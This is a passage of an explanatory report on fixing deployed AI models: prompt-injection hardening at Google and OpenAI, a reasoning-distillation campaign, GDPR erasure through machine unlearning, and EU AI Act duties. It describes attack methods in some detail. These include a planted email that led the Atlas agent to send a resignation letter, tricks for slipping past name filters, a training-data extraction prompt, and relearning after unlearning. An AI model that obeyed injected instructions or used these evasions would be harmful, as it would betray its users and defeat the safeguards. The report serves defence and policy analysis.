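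The figures are for two models from 2025 and may not hold for the Gemini of December 2026. Google also tested the models against the same attackers it used in training, so the figures do not show how well Gemini 2.5 would have resisted an unfamiliar method. Shi and colleagues considered training necessary but not sufficient, and recommended combining it with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted part of the system.

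### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Its agent can read pages, click and type in the user's browser, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Users could also run the agent without their account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" helped them supervise it on sensitive sites. Within days of the launch, people posted examples of successful prompt injections on social media.

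OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes how the company now looks for prompt injections before outsiders do. It trained a language model as an attacker, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attacks. Before committing to an attack, the model can try it several times in a simulator, which returns the actions and private reasoning the Atlas agent would produce. The model uses these to revise the attack.

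Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should find some weaknesses before they do. Its attacks also target longer sequences of actions than Google's tests, which involve a single tool use. OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in external reports.

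OpenAI demonstrated one of the attacks it found. The attacker had placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and followed its instructions, sending the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

A new class of attacks found in this way prompted a safety update. OpenAI trained the agent against them, focusing on attacks that still succeeded, and released the resulting checkpoint to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the agent. Records of successful attacks can reveal gaps in monitoring or in the agent's instructions, which OpenAI can fix without retraining. The company plans to add attacks it sees in real use to the same process.

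OpenAI makes a good case for the method but gives no attack success rates, so outsiders can't judge how much the December update helped. Google's results are a reason for caution, because training against known attackers halved their average success rate but one of them still succeeded almost every time on one tool. OpenAI's attacker keeps learning, so the agent should be less likely to improve only against old attacks. Whether that is enough depends on how much outsiders' attacks differ from those the agent trained on.

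OpenAI does not expect to finish this work because it considers prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hopes to make attacks more difficult and expensive. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug". An agent is useful because it can read something new and act on it, and attackers exploit that ability.

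### Limiting the damage

Since training can't bring the success rate to zero, developers also try to reduce what a successful attack can do. A rough formula separates the two:

expected harm = attacks encountered × success rate × average damage per successful attack

Adversarial training makes prompt injections less likely to succeed, and restricting the agent's access limits the damage when one does. For example, an agent that is not logged in to a user's bank may be just as easy to fool, but the attacker gains much less. OpenAI therefore advises Atlas users to stay logged out where they can, to check what they are approving when the agent asks for confirmation, and to give specific instructions. A broad request such as "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

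OpenAI has since added Lockdown Mode, a stricter, optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle highly sensitive information. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, it restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live browsing, file downloads and the agent itself. This leaves fewer ways for an injected instruction to send data out, but it also makes the agent much less useful.

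In November 2026 TechRadar reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT's previews of web pages could open pop-up windows outside the isolated area meant to contain them. An attacker could have used this to steal data or passwords, and the researchers did not rule out that it could also have been used to deliver malware. In some cases the user would not have had to click anything.

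OpenAI repaired the fault on its own servers through ordinary software maintenance. Adversarial training could not have fixed it, because the model did not cause it. Such a fault is easier to fix permanently than a model's tendency to follow instructions from third parties, since engineers can identify the faulty permission and remove it. But each new feature in the application can introduce another fault, so Lockdown Mode will need updates too.

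### A repair with published figures

OpenAI has published success rates before and after an update for a related problem, in which the attacker is the user, who tries to extract a model's private reasoning for adversarial distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, of 30 September 2026, describes a real attempt that began by early July. Its operators manipulated their exchanges with the models until the models reproduced the reasoning, without breaking into a database or defeating the company's encryption.

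In the internal test that OpenAI reported in November, the success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report on the results. Both results combine data from six attacker models.

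The update reduced the attacker's success rate with reasoning from an earlier request from 54.0% to 0.2%, a factor of 270. For an attacker who can choose to use reasoning from the current request instead, the best available success rate fell by only a factor of 60, from 54.0% to 0.9%.

That is still a very large reduction, and it matters more here than it would for prompt injection, where a single success may be enough for a thief to empty a bank account. Someone who wants to train a model needs a great many examples, and cutting the yield from 540,000 per million requests to 9,000 means they need 60 times as many requests to collect the same number.

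Besides changing the models' training and using classifiers, OpenAI tied the protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it, according to IT之家. If a user alters an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, and older models with weaker protections cannot read the new models' reasoning. These fixed rules apply whether or not the model recognises an attack, which may help explain why success against earlier requests fell so far.

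Attackers could exploit the older model for as long as customers can use it. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, says that OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. The company also acts each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that it links to copying campaigns.

The update may prevent less harm than the extraction rates suggest. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the exact reasoning, and the other received only the summaries and answers available to ordinary users. OKDIARIO reports that the first copy usually did better after initial fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the other copy did better with less. Hiding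 the exact reasoning may therefore slow copying in some conditions without preventing it.

### Why outside tests are stronger evidence

OpenAI's extraction test is much better than replaying old attacks because the attackers adapted to the system's responses. But OpenAI chose the attackers, decided how long they could try and defined success. It also has a commercial interest in a low figure. An outside tester who chose different attackers might get a very different result. In Google's calendar tests, Gemini 2.5 would have seemed perfectly safe to a tester who used only Beam Search, and almost defenceless to one who used only TAP.

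Average success rates can hide the same problem. If six attackers make equal numbers of attempts and succeed 0.2% of the time overall, five could be failing every time while the sixth succeeds 1.2% of the time. Real attackers would copy the one that works. The average also doesn't cover methods that the developer did not think of, and a developer is likely to overlook the same methods when designing the safeguard and when testing it.

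A developer's own testers have advantages over outsiders. OpenAI's attacker for Atlas could read the agent's private reasoning, and few outsiders have access to as much computing power. When a developer reports that its own attacker succeeded, as Google did with the 94.6%, the result is convincing because the company had reason to prefer a lower number. A report that the attacker failed needs more support, since the attacker may have been too weak or too familiar to the model.

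Outsiders are also more likely to test parts of the product that the developer's model tests leave out, as Check Point did with ChatGPT's page previews. The best evidence would come from independent testers who have the developer's level of access, choose their own attacks and can publish the success rates. OpenAI has decided to give four outside evaluators deeper access to its models and systems. They could provide this evidence for Atlas if they test prompt injection before and after each update and report the results.

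## Removing personal data from a trained model: ChatGPT and European privacy law

A developer may also have to change a deployed model because someone objects to what it says about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask a company to correct inaccurate data about them (rectification). In some cases they can also have their data erased, for example if the company had no legal right to use it. The company normally has one month to act and can take two more if the request is complex.

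These rights suit a customer database, where an employee can find a person's record and delete it. A language model has no such record, because whatever it has learned about a person is spread across billions of weights and mixed with everything else it has learned.

### Italy's order and the annulled fine

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation and ten days later ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) listed nine measures OpenAI had to take, seven of them before the ban could end. One was to provide an online tool through which people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, could have false statements about themselves corrected. If correction was technically impossible,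 OpenAI had to erase the data.

That alternative makes sense for a database, where deleting an entry is at least as easy as correcting it. In a model, both would mean changing the weights. On 28 April, the day ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI told the authority that it had provided a form for objections and erasure requests but was still researching rectification, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

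In the 2024 decision, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several failings, including training its models without first identifying a legal basis and not checking users' ages. The fine did not cover false answers. The Garante considered that possible violation ongoing because OpenAI was constantly developing its accuracy measures. By then OpenAI had a recognised Irish subsidiary, so the Garante referred the matter of false answers to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

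On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment. The DPC took on that role for OpenAI in February 2024, nearly nine months before the Italian decision. The judge held that the Garante should have transferred the entire case to the DPC that February, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

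In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that the judge never showed how the Irish regulator could punish conduct that had ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If the Irish regulator can't punish that conduct, nobody can. They think the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

The ruling changed little for erasure and rectification, because the question of false answers was already before the Irish authorities. The 2023 ban had more practical effect than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice and let people opt out of training.

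### The complaints from noyb

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints about false answers from ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, the company said it could block answers to prompts containing the man's name, but doing so would also block all other information about him. The Austrian regulator passed the case to the DPC.

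The second complaint, from March 2025, concerned a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison, and it included some correct details of his life. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reported in October 2026 that the DPC now also handles this complaint.

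Jansen points out that a false answer of this kind is new content, not a copy of an incorrect document. Even if every page about the Norwegian man had been removed from the training data, ChatGPT could still have invented a crime. Jansen also argues that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

Neither complaint had produced a published ruling on these points by early December 2026. The DPC mostly works by talking to companies before and after a launch. Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026) describes a supervision unit that dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. It made recommendations on 59% of the AI launches of 2024 and 2025, and 95% went ahead without the unit delaying them. The unit does not certify that a product complies with the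 GDPR, so a company that follows its advice still doesn't know whether blocking a name counts as erasing the data.

### When a model itself contains personal data

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the DPC's request. The Board said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that a model isn't anonymous just because it consists only of numbers.

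Under the Board's test, a model counts as anonymous only if the probability that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the probability that a user would obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board set no numerical limit. The form of release matters under this test because a person who has downloaded the weights can try many more kinds of attack than a person typing into ChatGPT.

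If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to its training data. If a developer has broken the law, a regulator can order it to erase the data and, if proportionate, the model. The Board also suggested that developers let people report memorised data, so that the developers can try to reproduce the problem and consider unlearning.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

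In training, the developer repeatedly shows the model some text, calculates how each weight should change to predict that text better, and makes a small change in that direction. After T steps, in the simplest version,

final weights = initial weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where η sets the size of each step and g₁, g₂ and so on are the gradients, which give the direction of change at each step. The text itself is no longer needed. If the developer later deletes a page that it used at step 1,000, the weights stay exactly as they were.

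Subtracting g₁₀₀₀ would not remove all of the page's effect, because the developer calculated g₁₀₀₁ using weights that the page had already changed, and this affected every later gradient too. To find out what the weights would have been without the page, the developer has to repeat the training from step 1,000. The same facts may also appear on other pages, which the person has not mentioned and the developer may not find.

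Models sometimes reproduce personal data word for word. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce passages from its training data, some with people's names and contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with $200 worth of queries. OpenAI then restricted that kind of prompt, which stopped the known attack but left the memorised text in the weights.

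### Blocking a name

The fastest response is to filter the model's output without changing its weights. The developer adds the person's name to a list, and software checks each answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if a listed name appears. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing.

Users discovered such a list in late 2024, when ChatGPT kept stopping mid-response at the name David Mayer. Edwards reported in a December 2024 Ars Technica article that several other names had the same effect. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had invented a prison sentence, and Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer, saying that a tool had flagged the name by mistake.

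A name filter affects everybody who shares the name. It also blocks true statements along with false ones, so ChatGPT can't tell people that a mayor exposed a bribery scandal, even if he wants them to know. Users can avoid the filter by asking about "the mayor who" did it, or by asking for the name with hyphens between the letters. Edwards described how an attacker could hide a blocked name in an image so that ChatGPT stops working when it processes the image.

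A narrower filter could use a classifier to block only a particular claim about a particular person. This would block fewer useful answers, but the classifier would need a record of the claim to detect it, so the developer would be storing the data it had been asked to delete.

### Retraining, in full or in shards

Of the four responses, only retraining is certain to remove a document's influence. The developer deletes the document and its duplicates, trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data, and repeats the fine-tuning and safety tests. The other three responses exist because of the high cost of retraining, described earlier.

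*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a way to retrain only part of the system, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer divides the training data into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. The models vote on every answer. When somebody asks for erasure, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain the data, returns to the checkpoint saved before that slice, and retrains that one model from there without the deleted data.

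This method removes the data as completely as full retraining does, because the other 19 models were never trained on it. On two comparatively simple classification tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues removed data 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as by full retraining. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method was only 1.36 times as fast.

Language models suit this method badly. Each of the 20 would learn from a twentieth of the text and would be much weaker than one model trained on everything, and running all of them for every word would be expensive. The savings also shrink when requests arrive together. If 40 people ask for erasure and each person's data is in one random shard, the expected number of shards to retrain is

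20 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 17.4

which is 87% of the work of full retraining. A person whose name appears on 50 unrelated web pages could affect nearly every shard alone.

Sharding is more practical when the data comes from a few identifiable suppliers. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, has separate components trained on different data sets, and an operator can switch off one component without retraining the others. A newspaper could withdraw its archive this way, but the method doesn't help a private individual whose details are scattered across the web.

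### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning fine-tunes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The developer prepares a forget set of data the model should lose and a retain set of data it should keep. The developer then fine-tunes the model on both sets and tests whether the result resembles a model trained without the forget set.

The obvious method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set to make each answer in it less probable. It has no natural stopping point, so it keeps pushing the model away from an answer long after the model has stopped giving it, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject.

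Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to fade out instead. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L_NPO = −(2/β) × E[ log σ( −β × log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ]

Here x is a question and y is the answer to forget. The model being trained gives that answer with probability π_θ(y|x), and the original model gave it with probability π_ref(y|x). Their ratio starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and E averages over the forget set. β controls how soon the push to forget weakens, and the factor 2/β makes its initial strength the same for every β.

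If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, NPO pushes the answer down with a strength of

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

relative to gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, and so is the strength. With β = 1, the strength has fallen to 0.2 by the time the answer is a ninth as probable as before. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it is still 0.89 at that point. NPO can still damage the model, only much more slowly, so developers usually add an ordinary training loss on the retain set.

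*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li et al., 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The method uses a layer in the middle of the network and a random direction. When the model reads text from the forget set, training pushes that layer's activity strongly in the random direction, so later layers receive something close to noise. When the model reads ordinary text, training keeps the layer's activity close to that of the original model.

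Li and colleagues wanted to remove dangerous knowledge rather than personal data. In a model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut the score on multiple-choice questions about biological weapons from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The score for general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Personal data is harder to remove in one respect, because the developer has to remove facts about one person while keeping similar facts about others.

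### TOFU and MUSE

Researchers can't easily test whether a model has forgotten a real person, because they rarely know everything it learned about that person. Maini and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by inventing 200 authors. They had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned another model on only the remaining authors, known as the retain set.

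TOFU measures usefulness with questions about the retained authors, real authors and general facts. To measure forgetting, it compares how the unlearned model and the comparison model rate right and wrong answers about the forgotten authors. If a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05, the two models are considered distinguishable. None of the simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried made the model forget well without harming it. NPO worked better, and Zhang and colleagues report reasonable results with it when forgetting half of the authors or more, whereas earlier methods worked poorly even for a tenth.

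A high p-value is weaker evidence than it appears, particularly when only two authors are to be forgotten, because their 40 questions may be too few to reveal a difference. The invented authors are also easier to forget than real people, because the model learned about each from 20 short answers at the end of its training rather than from years of web pages.

*MUSE* (2024), by Weijia Shi, Jaechan Lee and colleagues, tests eight unlearning methods against six criteria, using news articles and the Harry Potter books. The model should neither quote the removed text nor retain the information in it. An outsider should not be able to tell whether the text was in the training data. The model should stay useful, and the method should work for large removal requests and for several in a row. The table gives scores out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on news.

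| Model | Quotes removed articles | Answers questions about removed articles | Answers questions about kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

NPO alone made the model unusable. With a retain set, NPO almost stopped the model from quoting the articles, but the model could still answer most of the questions about them that it could before. That might be a success for a novelist worried about copying, but it is close to a failure for somebody who wants a false or private fact removed, because the fact matters more to them than the wording.

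Quoting less than the comparison model is also a fault. The comparison model scores 20.8 because news articles are partly predictable. A model that scores 1.2 avoids the text unnaturally, and an attacker who notices this can infer what somebody asked the developer to remove.

MUSE tested successive removal requests by splitting a larger set of news articles into four parts of about 800,000 tokens each and removing them one after another. With each request, the methods worked less well and the models became less useful. A service with hundreds of millions of users could receive far more than four requests.

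### When requests keep coming

Later work has reduced the damage done by long sequences of removal requests. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, leave the original weights unchanged and train small sets of additional weights for the requests, designed to interfere with one another as little as possible. A detector compares each question with the removed material and sets how strongly the additional weights are applied, which limits the damage to unrelated answers. However, anyone who can switch off the additional weights can recover the original model, so the method is closer to an output filter than to erasure.

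*FIT* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) does change the model's own weights. It filters the deletion requests, selects the layers most relevant to each one and changes only those layers. Xu and colleagues tested it on four open models, with hundreds of successive deletions involving personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content. They report that it balanced forgetting and usefulness better than earlier methods and resisted attempts to restore the deleted material. Attackers who design their attempts around FIT may do better, as attackers who adapted to Gemini's defences did.

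The more serious problem is that removed material can return at all. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, which could not be inferred from the ones used in retraining. The information must therefore still have been in the weights.

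The retraining data doesn't have to be related to what was removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models treated with RMU on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the dangerous abilities. A developer could accidentally do something similar when fine-tuning a deployed model, which it does for many reasons, including safety. A later section covers how one protection affects another.

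Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that material can return without any further training. Companies often make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve usefulness kept on average 21% of the material they were meant to forget. After quantisation to 4 bits per weight, the average rose to 83%. These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can undo small changes. A developer that tests only the full model can therefore miss material that returns in the rounded version it deploys.

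More thorough removal is possible but takes a lot of computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a partly or wholly reset network to imitate the answers of an unlearned model. The new network learns the behavior that the unlearned model shows, but much less of the knowledge that the model still holds and suppresses. This method came close to the robustness of retraining without the data, using 60 to 80% of the computing. A developer with that much computing available may decide to retrain without the data instead, to be certain that it is gone.

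### A year of monthly requests

Suppose that 40 people a month ask a developer to remove their data, and that each request covers 50,000 tokens. The developer's model is the one from the earlier example, which has 8 billion parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 500,000 chip-hours, or $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. To unlearn the data, the developer goes over the forget set and an equally large retain set five times. Each month's unlearning therefore processes 20 million tokens, which takes one chip about 40 minutes.

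| Policy | Runs in a year | Computing cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain after every request | 480 | $480 million |
| Retrain once a month | 12 | $12 million |
| Retrain affected shards once a month (20 shards) | 12 | about $10 million |
| Unlearn after every request | 480 | about $16 |
| Unlearn once a month, starting from last month's model | 12 | about $16 |
| Unlearn once a month, starting from the original model | 12 | about $100 |

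The figure for shards assumes that each person's data is in one shard. For a small model, monthly retraining is expensive but possible. For a model the size of Grok 4, a single run would cost nearly $700 million at the same prices. The computing for unlearning costs very little, and testing the result would cost far more.

Unlearning from the previous model adds each month's damage to what is already there, whereas retraining starts afresh each time, so its mistakes do not build up. If every individual unlearning run preserves 99.9% of the model's usefulness, 480 runs leave 62%. If a monthly batch does ten times as much damage as a single request, 12 batches leave 89%. Batching is better under these assumptions because each run handles 40 people but does only ten times the damage. Real damage would be less regular, and would probably most affect the model's answers about people and subjects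 similar to those removed.

An update can also undo earlier removals. Suppose each monthly update restores the data of 5% of the people for whom earlier updates had suppressed it. By the end of December, the data of 112 of the 480 people would be back in the model, and most of those people would have made their requests in the first half of the year. To find these failures, the developer would have to test every request received so far after each update, which means 3,120 checks in the year instead of 480.

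Starting from the original model each month avoids building on an already damaged one. But the December run has to remove all 480 people's data at once, and MUSE found that larger forget sets are harder to handle. The developer also has to keep the original weights and everybody's data to repeat the process. It would need a legal justification for storing data that people had asked it to delete.

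A monthly schedule also fits poorly with the GDPR's one-month limit. Someone who sends a request the day after an unlearning run waits a month for the next one, and testing adds to the delay. It makes sense for the developer to block the output as soon as it accepts a request, unlearn in batches, and leave the data out when it next trains a model from scratch. The block should stay in place after unlearning, because the data may come back.

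### Is suppression enough?

In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority gave the best-known argument for suppressing personal data in a chatbot's output instead of removing it from the model. It held that language models store no personal data, only numerical relations between fragments of words. People's rights would then apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model, and a developer that reliably kept personal data out of the output would meet the law's requirements.

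EU law on search engines gives some support for blocking personal data in ChatGPT's answers without removing it from the model. Since 2014, the EU's Court of Justice has required Google to remove certain links from the results for a person's name, although the pages remain online and other searches can still find them. But OpenAI has less reason to leave the data in the model, because it trained the model itself, whereas Google did not write the pages it links to, and their publishers have rights of their own.

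The opposing view is that hiding data does not count as "erasure". A company that hid a customer's record from its staff but kept it on the server would not have erased it. The extraction of 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT shows that a model can retain data that its normal answers never reveal. The relearning experiments show the same for models from which data has supposedly been removed. noyb argued in its Norwegian complaint that a company can't ignore the GDPR by hiding false information from users while still processing it internally.

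Opinion 28/2024 is hard to reconcile with the general form of the Hamburg position, because the Board accepted that weights can contain personal data. This does not mean that every request requires a change to the weights. The Board considers how likely it is that someone could extract the data by reasonable means, and a strong filter can lower that likelihood when users can reach the model only through the developer's service. The filter offers no protection once people can download the weights, because they can run the model without it.

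Requiring removal from the weights does not guarantee erasure, because approximate unlearning often only suppresses the data inside the model. Cooper and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model can produce information similar to what was removed by generalising from other data. A regulator that accepted any change to the weights as erasure could reward a developer for a method that ten fine-tuning examples can reverse, while penalising another for using a filter that works.

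A better legal test would measure how much effort it takes to extract the data after quantisation and after some further training. For hosted models, a well-tested filter might pass. For published weights, probably only retraining or something nearly as thorough would. The Norwegian complaint needs a different test because the murders were never in the training data, so there is no source to delete. The man needs ChatGPT to stop attributing invented crimes to him, and fine-tuning the model to state when it has no information about a person would help him more than unlearning.

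## The EU AI Act: safety duties that last as long as the model is on the market

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to keep looking for dangers themselves for as long as they offer the model, whereas privacy law usually requires a developer to act when somebody makes a request. The AI Act duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

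The duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, such as harm to public health or security. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so it counts as general-purpose but is not presumed to pose systemic risk. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, which is 50 times the higher threshold.

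### What the law requires and what signatories promise

*Article 53*, in the current text published by the European Commission, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation, including test results, up to date. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see it. Developers must also give a separate version to companies that build on the model. Developers that release a model under an open licence are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

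Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

The specific deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary set of commitments for developers. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. A developer that does not sign still has the four duties, and under *Article 55* it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

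CSET probably overstates the benefit of signing the code when it writes that regulators will assume signatories comply with the Act. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Act grants a formal presumption of compliance only to developers that follow a European harmonised standard. Conversely, a signatory that files an incident report a day late breaks its commitment under the code, but the Commission would have to show that the delay was "undue" before it could fine the company.

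### What triggers each duty

The table lists the main promises that continue after release. A developer uses a Model Report to explain to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable.

| Duty under the code | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Short evaluations | Points the developer chooses in advance, such as a date or wider user access | When the model reaches that point |
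| Monitoring | Release | Continues until the developer retires the model |
| Review of the company's safety framework | Grounds to believe that the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it | Every 12 months, or sooner if such grounds appear |
| Updated Model Report | Grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for acceptable risk | A reasonable time, or before release if the developer's own change is the cause |
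| Regular Model Report for the company's most capable models | Passage of time | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| First incident report | The developer learns that its model contributed to a serious incident, or has good reason to suspect it | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Developers can monitor a model by collecting user feedback, paying for reports of faults, or searching forums and known malware for signs of misuse. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They don't have to give this access if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Developers normally can't hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

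Further training, new tools, better test methods, and a serious incident or near miss can each undermine the case for acceptable risk. The incident may involve a similar model from another company, so a successful attack on one developer's model can oblige its competitors to reconsider their own. The six-monthly report is unnecessary if the model has not changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month.

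Serious harm includes harm to mental health, so if a chatbot seriously worsened a user's psychosis, the developer might have to report it within 15 days of learning of the model's role. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Urgent fixes

A developer could object that these reports delay repairs. When a deliberate change to a model requires an updated Model Report, a signatory must finish the report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change, even in an emergency. Anthropic can retrain a filter in less than an hour, whereas SecureBio's outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took more than two weeks.

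The rule applies to fewer repairs than the objection assumes. A new filter that blocks one more jailbreak normally strengthens the case that the risk is acceptable, so it should not require a new report first. A rollback restores a version that the developer has already assessed, and signatories need not repeat parts of an assessment that still hold. Loosening a filter, as Anthropic did for biology in August, is more likely to require an assessment before release, which makes sense because it reduces protection.

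The jailbreak that prompted the repair may also require an updated report, but the developer can write this one afterwards, within a reasonable time. The developer does not need the AI Office's permission for the repair. It sends the office an updated Model Report within five business days of approving it internally. It can postpone delivery by up to 15 business days if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it provides an interim report at once. The extension does not postpone the risk assessment. Incident reports are more flexible: the first one can leave out the analysis of causes and record what the developer does not yet know.

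An urgent repair is difficult to handle when it retrains the weights and might change other behaviour. The developer has to judge whether the change is material, and Samwald and colleagues give no numerical test for this. The developer could block the attack immediately with an outer filter and assess the new weights before releasing them. That would take longer than releasing everything at once, but it could catch side effects like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI overlooked in its own update.

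### The same model or a new one

The European Commission interprets a model's life as starting with its large initial training run and including everything the same developer does to it afterwards, whatever the product is called. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o would all count as versions of one model, because they build on the same initial training run. A model that starts from a new large training run counts as a new model, even if it replaces the old one under the same name.

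Another company that modifies the model can become responsible for the result. This happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, which the Commission presumes when

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission will decide case by case what counts as significant. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a specific threshold, stating that companies take on these duties only when they exceed one third.

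Suppose a hospital supplier fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens so that it stops giving dangerous advice about doses. The fine-tuning takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. One third of the original training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, 500,000 times as much, so the supplier does not become the model's provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for it.

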